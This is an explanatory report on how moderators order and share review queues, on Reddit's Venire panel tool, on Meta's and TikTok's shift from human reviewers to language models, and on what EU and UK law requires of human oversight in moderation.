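Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together moderated 408 subreddits. All but four used the moderation queue, and 56 at least sometimes worked through it in order. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still going on. Others started with the oldest because it seemed fairer, or because they didn't want to leave a wrongly filtered post waiting.

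Some moderators reviewed posts before comments because more people see posts, while others started with comments because personal attacks were more likely there. Some prioritized users' reports and others prioritized filtered items. A few cleared the easy cases first, then turned to the most serious ones. The moderator who supplied the study's title looked for clusters of reports, as a firefighter might look for several smoke alarms sounding at once, because a cluster could mean a whole discussion needed locking.

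No single order serves all these purposes, and some teams hardly need to order their queue. One respondent's queue rarely held more than 150 items, and they could usually clear it in under ten minutes, or less than four seconds per item for a queue of 150. Where there is always a backlog, the order determines which posts moderators read in time. The survey can't show which order suits which kind of team, because it had no question linking moderators' habits to particular subreddits. Its subreddits were also found through people who post in forums about moderation, who are probably keener than most.

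Some moderators also skip hard cases and leave them for a more experienced colleague, with or without a note. "Better to wait than to act too fast and regret it," one explained. Without a note, the next moderator can't tell that anyone has looked at the case, so several people may read it and all leave it. While reviewing, 58% consult other moderators, often in a separate chat, and 38% don't.

The opposite problem is a collision, when two moderators work on the same item at once. About three-quarters of respondents had experienced one. Most of them found collisions rare, but many on large teams encountered them frequently. The newer version of Reddit shows when colleagues are active, but one moderator found these signs too subtle and unreliable to use, and usually discovered a collision when trying to ban someone a colleague had already banned.

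### Ten moderators and one list

A year earlier, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Modeling the Modqueue*, had simulated the effect of collisions. In their model, teams of two to ten moderators clear 100 reports that each take five units of time. Everyone sees the same list and picks the first unfinished report 60% of the time and the second 40%. When one moderator finishes a report, anyone else working on it has wasted their effort.

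Ten moderators who never collided would finish in 50 units of time. The ten in the simulation took 208 on average, about as long as 2.4 moderators would take without collisions. Each simulated moderator opened about 60 reports but completed only ten.

The researchers then tried reordering the list and marking reports that someone was already reviewing. The percentages are averages across team sizes.

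| Change | Collisions | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Half the team sees the list in reverse | 50% fewer | 36% shorter |
| Each moderator sees a different random order | 61% fewer | 54% shorter |
| A "being reviewed" mark that everyone always heeds | None | The shortest possible |

The mark helped even when moderators heeded it only sometimes. Each 20-percentage-point increase in how often they heeded it cut the time by about 11%.

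The model exaggerates the problem, as the paper acknowledges. Ten people who work at the same moment and choose between two reports will almost inevitably duplicate each other's work, whereas real volunteers are online at different hours. The remedies still make sense, and some moderators in the later survey already worked from the far end or the middle of the queue to avoid reviewing the same reports as their colleagues.

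In a real queue, a random order could put a threat below 80 pieces of spam. This problem couldn't appear in the simulation because all its reports were equally urgent. A "being reviewed" mark leaves urgent items at the top, so it looks like the better remedy if moderators notice it.

In the simulation, moderators' longest unbroken runs of toxic reports averaged about five. Alternating toxic and harmless reports in the list lengthened these runs instead of shortening them when moderators also avoided collisions perfectly. With two moderators, for example, one may take reports 1, 3 and 5, all toxic, while the other gets the harmless ones in between.

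### How often moderators overrule each other

A collision can be useful. One moderator in the survey used conflicting decisions by new recruits to teach them. Without a collision or a complaint, the team may never learn that its members disagree.

Alipour and colleagues could count only disputes recorded in the log, in which two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. These disputes accounted for 13.5% of all actions. The researchers describe this as one in seven cases, but each disputed case involves at least two actions, so disputes affected at most about 8% of the posts and comments. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore something the bot had removed. Most of these disputes therefore involved people correcting a filter rather than disagreeing with each other.

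Hidden disagreement is probably more common. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators rejudged old comments from large subreddits. Their decisions differed from the original outcome 26% and 28% of the time.

When one person reversed another's decision, the person who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among people who often moderate for years, and senior moderators may simply feel freer to overrule junior ones.

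The researchers also tested how well six language models could predict the final decision. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on cases that people had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on disputes between people. Those models are now out of date, and the researchers gave them each comment without the conversation around it. But a better model might not do much better on the disputes, because the "correct" answer was just the last moderator's decision. The researchers think sending ambiguous cases to several moderators is more promising.

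### Why three votes can beat one

As in the earlier example with hateful tweets, a majority vote of three people is more accurate than any one of them if each is right 90% of the time and they err independently. All three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9³), and exactly two are right in another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right in 97.2%.

If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right in only 90% of cases, and the team has done three times the work without improving accuracy. If all three get the same 5% of cases wrong and make their other errors independently, the majority is right in about 94% of cases.

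### How Venire picks the cases

Koshy and colleagues designed Venire, named after an old legal order to assemble a jury, to choose cases for panels on Reddit. It works in five steps:

1. A language model learns from the subreddit's moderation log. It takes in a comment and a marker for one particular moderator, and predicts how that moderator would rule.
2. When a new comment arrives, the model makes a separate prediction for every moderator on the team.
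3. Venire recommends a panel if it predicts that neither side will have the support of 70% of the team. It also recommends one if a moderator enters a decision that it expects at least 80% of the team to reject.
4. The moderator chooses whether to start a panel. Otherwise, that one person's decision stands.
5. A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Anyone on the team can vote, but nobody can see which way the others voted before casting their own vote.

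Most cases in a real log have only one decision, so they can't be used to train a model on past disagreements, although that would be simpler. A model that predicts each moderator's vote can still learn from these cases, because it can learn each moderator's habits from a different set of cases.

### From 30% of cases to 60%

Koshy and colleagues used a simulation to test how to choose cases for a second opinion, using comments that several people had already labelled. For each comment, they drew one person's label at random as the first decision, then sent a chosen share of the comments to panels. A panel added a second person's label, and a third if the first two differed. They measured consistency as how often the final decision matched the majority of everyone who had labelled the comment.

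The first dataset had 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them.

The second dataset was smaller but closer to real moderation. The researchers hired 34 crowdworkers to apply the rule against rudeness used by ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debate. The model learned from 3,280 comments with one label each and was tested on 200 comments with about ten labels each. This time, around 60% of comments had to go to panels for decisions to be nearly as consistent as if all of them had.

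The model clearly did better than choosing panel cases at random, since sending a random 60% of cases to panels would bring, on average, only 60% of the possible gain. But it saves only a modest number of votes. If every panel waits for three votes, a team that sends 60% of its 1,000 cases to panels would cast 2,200 votes, compared with 3,000 if every case went to a panel and 1,000 if none did.

The best way to choose cases for a second opinion was to pick those where the first decision went against the predicted majority. Picking those with the most predicted disagreement did little for consistency. If 60% of a team would remove a comment, one moderator matches the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so only 65% of the time. But if 80% would remove it and the first moderator keeps it, two more moderators will both vote to remove it, reversing the decision, 64% of the time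 (0.8 × 0.8).

The model was also poor at recognising contested comments. In the rudeness test, it correctly predicted whether a comment was contested 62% of the time, about as often as crowdworkers did. The published figures imply that about 39% of the comments were contested, so a program that always predicted agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. Predicting the majority's decision was easier, and the model got that right 77% of the time.

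These tests used crowdworkers, who judged whatever comments the researchers gave them. Real moderators choose their cases, and a moderator who mostly handles obvious insults leaves little evidence of how they would judge a subtle insult. A model trained on a real moderation log could therefore be less accurate at predicting some moderators' decisions than it appears.

### Six moderators pretend to be new

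Koshy and colleagues then trained Venire on ChangeMyView's real log and asked six Reddit moderators to use it as if they had just joined that subreddit's team. Each moderator spent about 20 minutes judging real comments and explaining their thinking aloud.

All six moderators started panels when they were unsure. One hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, which only some people would take as an insult. Another said they would use a panel to guard against their own bias, because they were more reluctant to remove comments they disagreed with.

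Five moderators considered starting a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own decision. Four took a matching prediction as a reason not to start one, usually to spare their colleagues the work. This is sensible if the model is right, but it also means that a case gets no second opinion when the moderator and the model make the same mistake.

Three participants felt that the predictions didn't sway their view of whether to remove a comment, and two tried to decide before looking at them. But one said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably "just go with what the model predicts". Deferring to the model in this way is natural for a newcomer, but it is also how automation bias starts. Venire hides colleagues' votes but not the predictions, so three panel members could still copy the same mistake from the model.

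Five of the six found Venire helpful in their role as newcomers. They could vote on a case without having to decide it alone, and they didn't need to interrupt the team's chat with every question. One described the model as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". In earlier interviews, moderators had also expected panels to give recruits a safety net and save senior colleagues from checking all their work.

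These are good reasons to try Venire with real recruits, but the sessions didn't test whether it helped people learn ChangeMyView's rule. Past decisions also include mistakes, which a newcomer may learn along with the rule.

Panels also take time. One moderator in the interviews said that if an answer takes three days, the post is effectively gone and the decision hardly matters. Another suggested letting one moderator act immediately and having the panel reverse the decision if necessary. This would suit threats and obvious abuse, but a harmless post that was removed could still lose its chance to be discussed while the panel voted.

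### Legitimate differences and predictable outcomes

Venire treats the majority's view as the right answer, but some questions, such as whether "Marxist" is an insult, may have no correct answer. Alipour and colleagues argue that disagreement can be legitimate and that disputed cases help a team work out its standards. A quick vote could cut discussion short, and the same minority might lose every time. One participant wanted the chance to argue the case with colleagues after being outvoted.

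Koshy and colleagues agree that moderation is subjective and that teams benefit from different perspectives, but they argue that users still need consistent decisions. People who see their comment removed while a similar one stays up may feel singled out, and will find it harder to learn the rule. A ChangeMyView moderator told the researchers that users of every political persuasion need to feel they are getting "a fair shake or they don't participate". Standards can reasonably differ between subreddits, but users need to know which standard applies in each one.

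The reply is convincing, but panels provide only some of that predictability. Suppose two users post identical comments and different moderators judge them:

| Share of the team that would remove the comment | Same outcome with one moderator each | Same outcome with a panel of three each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 60% | 52% | 54% |

Panels correct the occasional odd decision when nearly all moderators agree, but when the team is split, a panel's vote on each comment is almost as unpredictable as one person's judgement. A split team would do better to discuss the question once and write the answer into its rules. Three of the eight moderators in the early interviews expected Venire to prompt such rule changes by showing them where they disagreed.

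## Meta since 2026: language models in place of reviewers

Venire predicts how moderators would vote but leaves the decision to them. Meta now lets language models make many of the decisions its reviewers used to make.

### From March to November 2026

On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these vendors, such as Accenture, supply reviewers and that the new systems use large language models.

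Meta promised to introduce each system only once it consistently did better than existing methods. It reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta didn't say how many contract workers would lose their jobs.

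In 2025, a contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The contractor said it laid them off because its contract with Meta had ended, so it is unclear whether AI played a part. In May 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 of its own staff, including some who worked on platform integrity, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

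In June the Financial Times reported that language models were handling half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta wanted to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that insiders thought Meta's main aim was to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denied. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models took over the first 50% in 2025. If that is right, much of the change came before Meta announced it.

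On August 26, a Reuters investigation revealed Project OT, a plan to reorganise Meta around AI, in which executives considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. This is weaker evidence about moderation than it may seem. Meta declined to say which teams, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, and Mark Zuckerberg called off a second round of layoffs. A more relevant detail is that hackers used a new AI customer support tool in June to get into well-known Instagram accounts. The tool may have been the support assistant from the March announcement, which can reset passwords.

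On November 25, The Guardian published accounts from several unnamed Meta employees, who described AI systems that often removed harmless posts and struggled with nuance, especially outside English. One employee tried to report problems to particular moderation teams and found that an entire team no longer existed.

Summaries of The Guardian's report differ on the size of the remaining teams. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) describes some teams as cut by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré describes them as having half or two-thirds of their former staff. A team of 30 would have 10 or 15 people left in the first case and 15 or 20 in the second.

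### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta answered the employees by saying that, on average, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations. It attributed these figures to its "latest tests", but it had given the Financial Times the same figures in June.

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose that in a test, people remove 700 posts that break the rules and 100 that don't. A model that matches Meta's figures would remove 770 that break the rules and 87 that don't, which is better in both respects. But because a model is cheap to run, Meta could have it judge five times as many posts of the same kind, and it would then wrongly remove 435. One employee similarly said that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale.

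An average can also hide poor results in some languages. Suppose 90% of the test posts are in English and human reviewers get 10% wrong in every language. If the model gets 8% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages, its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate. But speakers of the other languages would see 50% more mistakes than before.

Settling the matter would require knowing which posts Meta tested. The most useful test would take a random sample from each language and report results separately for ordinary posts and posts from the review queue. It would also require the underlying error rates, since 13% fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 20% to 17.4% or from 2% to 1.74%, and separate counts of wrongful removals and missed violations. Meta's wording suggests that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, but it's ambiguous.

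A comparison between models and reviewers also depends on who decides the correct answers. heise online reports that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers also supplied the answers for the test, the model would get credit for repeating their mistakes. Experts should instead judge the posts without knowing whether a person or a model made the original decision. The result also depends on the reviewers' experience. In OpenAI's 2023 test, GPT-4 matched lightly trained moderators but did worse than experienced ones.

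The employees' accounts don't establish an error rate either, because staff hear about mistakes through complaints and The Guardian's sources may be unhappier than most employees. The accounts are better evidence that mistakes have become harder to fix. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anybody who could help with a complicated case.

### How a language model applies a written policy

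A conventional classifier needs new labels and retraining whenever a rule changes. With a language model, the trust-and-safety team can instead edit the policy text in the model's instructions. The team gives the model this text, followed by the post and its images, and asks which label applies. The model may also give a short reason and name the rule it relied on. Other software then removes the post, adds a warning or leaves it alone.

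Platform policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's. They labelled 4,000 real posts and used them to test how well models applied Bluesky's policy.

The amount of detail made a large difference. When the models had only a short definition of each label, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules on what each label covers, including the exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. (Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had to borrow those of Hive, its image classifier.)

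Models may not use the whole policy. When the researchers asked Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, for policy excerpts to support its decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, it never cited half of the 177 rules, possibly because few of the posts involved them. A citation also doesn't prove that the model relied on that rule, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

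### Random posts and moderated posts

Majumdar and colleagues compared two ways of guiding the models. One was to give them the full written policy. The other was to show them earlier decisions by Bluesky, ten typical posts for each label, along with ten safe ones. These are the results on 1,000 random posts and on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled:

| System | Precision, random | Recall, random | Precision, moderated | Recall, moderated |
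|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, written policy | 55% | 67% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 53% | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemma 4, written policy | 42% | 67% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemma 4, examples | 31% | 92% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6, written policy | 31% | 58% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 27% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The models look much better on the moderated posts, mainly because 83.7% of those posts broke the rules, compared with 2.7% of the random ones. A program that flagged every moderated post would have a precision of about 84% and a recall of 100%. Bluesky's own system gets these scores in the last row because it had labelled all the moderated posts. Gemini's 88% is only slightly better than flagging everything.

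Gemini did worse on the moderated posts in one respect, wrongly flagging a much larger share of the harmless ones. The published figures imply that, with the written policy, it wrongly flagged about 110 of 163 harmless moderated posts (two-thirds), compared with about 13 of some 976 harmless random posts (1.3%). The harmless moderated posts were probably much harder to judge, since Bluesky's system had already misjudged them. Precision stayed high because so few of the moderated posts were harmless.

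Recall differs for another reason. Bluesky's software or staff had already found every violation in the moderated set, so most were presumably fairly easy to recognise. The random set also included violations that Bluesky had missed.

A company in Meta's position therefore can't assume that a model that does well on the review queue will do as well on the rest of the site. If Gemini judged a million posts like the random ones, it would correctly flag about 16,000 and wrongly flag about 13,000. The flagged posts would make an excellent queue for human reviewers, but the model's flags would be a poor basis for removing posts automatically.

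The random sample apparently contained only about 24 violations, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points. Gemini with the written policy found 16 of the violations and Bluesky found three. In the earlier audit, which seems to have used the same posts, Bluesky found six of 27. As in that audit, the researchers supplied the reference answers and no professional moderators judged the same posts, so the comparison doesn't test Meta's claim about people.

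### Why instructions may be more practical than examples

Gemini did about equally well with either kind of guidance. With examples, Gemma found 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to 49. Those results are useful if a person checks the 71 flagged posts, but would do a lot of damage if software removed them all, because most of them aren't violations.

Using the examples most similar to the post under review worked much worse than using typical ones, because the models then flagged too many posts as rude or as breaking other rules. Examples can also pass on a platform's mistakes, since a model cannot detect which of Bluesky's labels are wrong.

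Written instructions also cost less than examples. Gemma took more than six times as long with examples because it had to process the extra images. With written instructions, labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost at most $49, or about 1.2 cents per post. A reviewer who earns $15 an hour (an invented wage) and takes 18 seconds per post, as Snapchat's did, costs 7.5 cents per post.

A model built for safety isn't necessarily better than a general one. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies, had a precision of 9% and a recall of 42% on the random posts when it used its own categories. It did better with Bluesky's policy, but still worse than Llama 4, the general model the researchers compared it with.

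### Longer reasoning on harder pairs

If a model returns only a label, a platform needs another way to tell which decisions a person should check. The platform could look at how long the model reasons before it answers.

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people to compare pairs of made-up posts and choose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs. Some pairs were easy because only one post contained a serious slur. In harder pairs, both posts contained the same slur, so the choice depended on details such as the topic and other users' replies.

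When the language was equally offensive, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the kinds of slur they contained, people's average time and the models' average reasoning length had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

For single decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. Reasoning length might therefore help a platform identify types of post that need human attention, but it would be a poor guide for individual posts. It also can't show that a model is wrong. A model may misread an unfamiliar insult after little reasoning, and the experiment had no correct answers to check the decisions against.

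Another option is to send people the posts on which two models disagree. In a similar test by Majumdar and colleagues, two researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.27). The posts on which models disagree seem to be difficult ones, and one person's verdict on them may not be much more reliable than a model's.

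### The work that is left for people

Meta plans to keep experts to design, train and evaluate its systems and to make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It hasn't promised that a person will decide every appeal about an individual post.

Careful policy writing becomes more important when a model applies the text directly. A reviewer can ask a colleague about an unclear rule, whereas a model will usually give an answer anyway. If an exception for satire is badly worded, the model may make the same mistake on millions of posts before anyone notices. Policy writers therefore need test sets with difficult examples of each exception to run before every change. People have to label those examples and replace them as slang and topics change.

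People also need to audit samples of what the models decide. If Meta checked 400 removals in each of 100 languages, and 5% of the removals in a language were wrong, the sample would usually put the error rate between about 3% and 7%. At 18 seconds each, the 40,000 checks would take 200 hours, or 600 hours with three reviewers per post. Finding three good reviewers for each language would be harder than finding the time, and a company that has ended its contracts with outside vendors may no longer have them. The audit would also need a sample of posts the models left up, to find missed violations.

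### Reviewers who see only hard cases

As models take over the easy posts, the remaining reviewers will see a larger share of hard ones. This could improve their judgement by giving them more practice with satire, reclaimed slurs and veiled threats. In a Facebook pilot, specialists reportedly became more accurate when they concentrated on a few rules, but they still saw easy posts too, so this is only indirect evidence.

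Reviewers who see only hard cases may learn less, because people learn from feedback, and feedback on a hard case is often just another person's opinion. The crowdworkers who rejudged disputed posts after two weeks contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who never sees ordinary posts may also forget what ordinary rudeness looks like and start to read hidden meanings into harmless jokes. Today's experienced reviewers learned the rules on thousands of easy posts that future recruits may never see.

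A company could easily misread a drop in reviewers' accuracy after a model takes over the easy posts. For example, a reviewer who is right on 95% of easy posts and 75% of hard ones is right on 91% overall if 80% of the queue is easy. If a model takes all the easy posts, the reviewer's accuracy drops to 75%, although the reviewer is as good as before.

A company could test whether reviewers lose skill by running the kind of randomised trial that Facebook's specialist pilot needed, giving one group a mixed queue and the other only hard cases. If the second group gets worse at judging easy test posts, mixing some ordinary posts back into its queue would be a cheap remedy.

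### TikTok's cuts in London and Dublin

TikTok began similar cuts in London before Meta's announcement. On August 22, 2025, it told its moderators there their jobs were at risk, seven days before they were due to vote on forming a union. About 400 lost their jobs before Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026).

TikTok argued in a letter to a committee of MPs that AI, outside companies and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. The committee noted that TikTok hadn't shared the data or risk assessment behind this claim, Nation.Cymru reports.

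The moderators have a different explanation. In its press release *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, Foxglove, a non-profit that supports their case, accuses TikTok of trying to stop the union and of moving the work to countries where it can pay less. Foxglove also cites internal documents from May 2025 in which TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, because some categories needed human judgement. Three former workers have brought a claim to an employment tribunal, which TikTok calls baseless. Better AI and a wish to avoid a union could both have played a part.

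TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated technology, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The other removals, up to 5.6 million, depended on people. Like Facebook's "proactive rate", the percentage doesn't measure how well the software works.

The cuts have since spread to Dublin, where about 300 TikTok workers are to leave overall and the company plans to create 320 new jobs, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes the platforms as relocating part of the work as well as automating it. Job losses in one city are therefore a poor measure of how many decisions software now makes in place of people.

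### The Oversight Board and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Oversight Board supports using language models on certain conditions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published a few days after the March announcement, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, and saw a benefit in sparing reviewers the worst content. But they wanted regular audits of actual performance, independent oversight, and published test results that show how the models do in different cultures and conflict zones.

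In October the Oversight Board began research on principles for the whole industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, and has asked the public for advice on questions such as which cases should go to a person. The access should make its report better informed, but outsiders still won't be able to check figures like the 13% unless Meta or the Board publishes the tests.

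The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group that campaigns for civil liberties online, wants firmer limits on automation. In July 2026 it recommended that automation assist human moderators rather than replace them, and that people decide appeals promptly. It also asked for regular bias audits, especially for less common languages. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF cited, the company's systems for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Those systems were older, and language models may do much better, but an average error rate across all languages would hardly have revealed the problem.

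EFF accepts that automation can spare moderators some terrible work, but points out that the people who train the models have to look at similar material. It disagrees with the Board mostly about whether good test results would be enough to justify replacing people. If a model makes fewer mistakes than reviewers in every language, requiring people to make the first decision would lead to more wrongful removals and more missed abuse.

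The case for human appeals is stronger. Majumdar and colleagues set up their models so that the same post and policy should produce the same decision each time. If a platform used that setting and sent an appeal back to the same model with no new information, the user would almost certainly lose, however bad the original mistake was. A different model, or a version that can read the user's explanation, might catch some of these errors. A person is more likely to err in different ways from the model, provided the review screen doesn't show the model's verdict first.

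## EU and UK law: what human oversight must include

European Union law already comes close to EFF's demand that people decide appeals. The Digital Services Act of 2022 lets companies use software to make the first decision about a post, but they can't leave complaints about that decision to software alone. They must also publish figures on their automation and reviewers. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's online law database, lists the Act as in force.

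Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes that describe how companies can meet their duties. The moderation measures in these codes mostly concern speed, accuracy, staffing and training, and usually let companies choose between people and software.

### First decisions and complaints in the EU

A company's duties under the Digital Services Act depend on what it does and how big it is. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, these matter most for human oversight:

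| Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|
| Any company that stores users' posts | Tell users why it removed or demoted a post, and what part software played |
| The same companies, unless they are small | Publish a yearly report covering complaints, reviewers' training and the accuracy of automated tools |
| Online platforms, unless they are small | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints |
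| Very large platforms | Report every six months, adding reviewers' qualifications and languages, and the software's accuracy in each language |

A small company has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A very large platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn, Snapchat and Wikipedia all qualify.

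According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms in August 2026. Reddit will be an awkward case because these platforms must report the people they "dedicate" to moderation, which may not include the volunteers who run subreddits. A newspaper's comment section is usually exempt from the rules for online platforms because it is a minor part of another service.

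The Act allows software to remove a post without anyone at the company looking at it. If this happens to a satirical post by a user in Lyon, the company must tell the user which rule the post broke, whether software found the post or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision. EU data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which might cover some account bans.

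The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the company must restore it. The company must also give reasons for its decision. Suitably qualified staff must supervise that decision, and software can't make it alone.

A user who still disagrees can go to court or to an independent dispute body. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision isn't binding. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

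People who report a post can complain too. A company must now decide on every report of illegal content and tell the sender its decision. Software can make that decision if the company discloses this. In 2020, Facebook left most reports of voter interference without a decision that anyone could appeal, which is no longer allowed for reports of illegal content. The duty to decide doesn't cover reports that a post only breaks the company's own rules.

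### Ofcom's targets for speed and accuracy

Under the version of Ofcom's illegal content code that took effect in March 2025, every social media service should be able to review suspected illegal posts and remove them swiftly. Further measures apply to services with more than 7 million monthly UK users, and to smaller ones with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm:

| Measure | What the company should do |
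|---|---|
| Order of review | Set a policy that considers how fast content is spreading, how severe it is and how likely it is to be illegal |
| Targets | Set targets for both speed and accuracy, and monitor the results |
| Resources | Provide enough to meet the targets, allowing for sudden surges and the languages of UK users |
| Paid moderators | Give them training and materials, with more where they misunderstand a type of harm |
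| Volunteer moderators | Give them materials |

A separate code for services that children are likely to use, which took effect in July 2025, has similar measures.

Ofcom's three factors for the order of review are the same ones Meta uses. Ofcom doesn't prescribe how to weigh them, so a company could still review a long list of viral posts before a threat to one schoolchild.

Companies also choose their own targets and don't have to publish them. A company that follows the codes counts as meeting the duties they cover, but companies may use other methods if they can justify them.

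In principle, a company could follow most of these measures with software alone. One exception is the measure on tools that match images against known child abuse material, under which people should review an appropriate proportion of the matches, starting with those most likely to be false. This resembles reviewing the most uncertain cases first, which worked well in Kivlichan and colleagues' simulation.

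If a language model handled appeals more accurately than people, a company could use it alone under Ofcom's code but not under the EU's Act. The EU's complaint rules set no minimum accuracy for the people or the software. However, very large platforms must also reduce serious risks, which can mean spending more on moderation.

### What the EU's database recorded

Since September 2023, very large platforms have had to send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public database run by the Commission. Other online platforms, except small ones, have had to do the same since 2024.

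*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) covers 156 million decisions that eight social media platforms filed in the first two months of the EU's DSA Transparency Database. Software detected most of the rule-breaking content and made most of the decisions. TikTok, with about 150 million monthly users in the EU, filed 100 million decisions, while X, with about 100 million users, filed only 270,000.

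Nearly all the decisions (99.8%) enforced a company's own terms rather than the law. X was again the exception, reporting that all the content it acted on was illegal. It also reported using no automation, and classified 99.8% of the content as "synthetic media" (artificially created material). It is hard to believe that almost all of it was synthetic.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) checked 353 million decisions from the database's first 100 days against the same platforms' transparency reports. A large share of the data was inconsistent, and X's data was the most inconsistent. The early figures on automation therefore partly reflect how each company reported its decisions.

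TikTok still relies heavily on automation, and software now accounts for over 97% of its video removals. But a database entry doesn't show whether a decision was right.

### One moderator for Bulgarian

Very large platforms' own reports give the number of reviewers for each EU language, which outsiders could previously only guess at. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) describes the first of these reports as a welcome new source of information on moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support.

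The number of moderators varied widely between languages and platforms. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language. YouTube and Meta had moderators for many languages, but millions of people in the EU, including users of X, posted in languages for which their platform had no moderators. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found substantial differences between platforms.

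X had one moderator for Bulgarian, and people posted about 92,000 tweets a day in that language, according to The Media Leader. It had a similar number of moderators for Italian, which had 78 times as many tweets. At 18 seconds a post, the average in the Snapchat experiment, one person could read about 1,400 posts in seven hours, or 1.5% of a day's Bulgarian tweets and 0.02% of a day's Italian tweets.

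Bulgarian had only one moderator, even though it was one of only two languages with more moderators per tweet than English. When that person is ill or on holiday, nobody is left to supervise complaints in Bulgarian, and even on a normal day no Bulgarian-speaking colleague can give a second opinion.

These counts can also mislead, because a reviewer who speaks three languages may appear in three totals, and a company with good software needs fewer people for first decisions. The duty to report covers only the official languages of EU countries, so a company needn't publish figures for Arabic or Russian, although many people in the EU speak them.

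### Why companies' error rates are hard to compare

The Digital Services Act requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but doesn't define either. One company might report how often auditors disagree with its software, while another might report how many removals it reverses on appeal.

Figures from appeals depend heavily on how many people appeal. Imagine two platforms that each remove a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly:

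| | Appealing is easy | Appealing is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Posts restored | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 20% |
| Share of removals reversed | 2% | 0.1% |
| True share of removals that were wrong | 5% | 5% |

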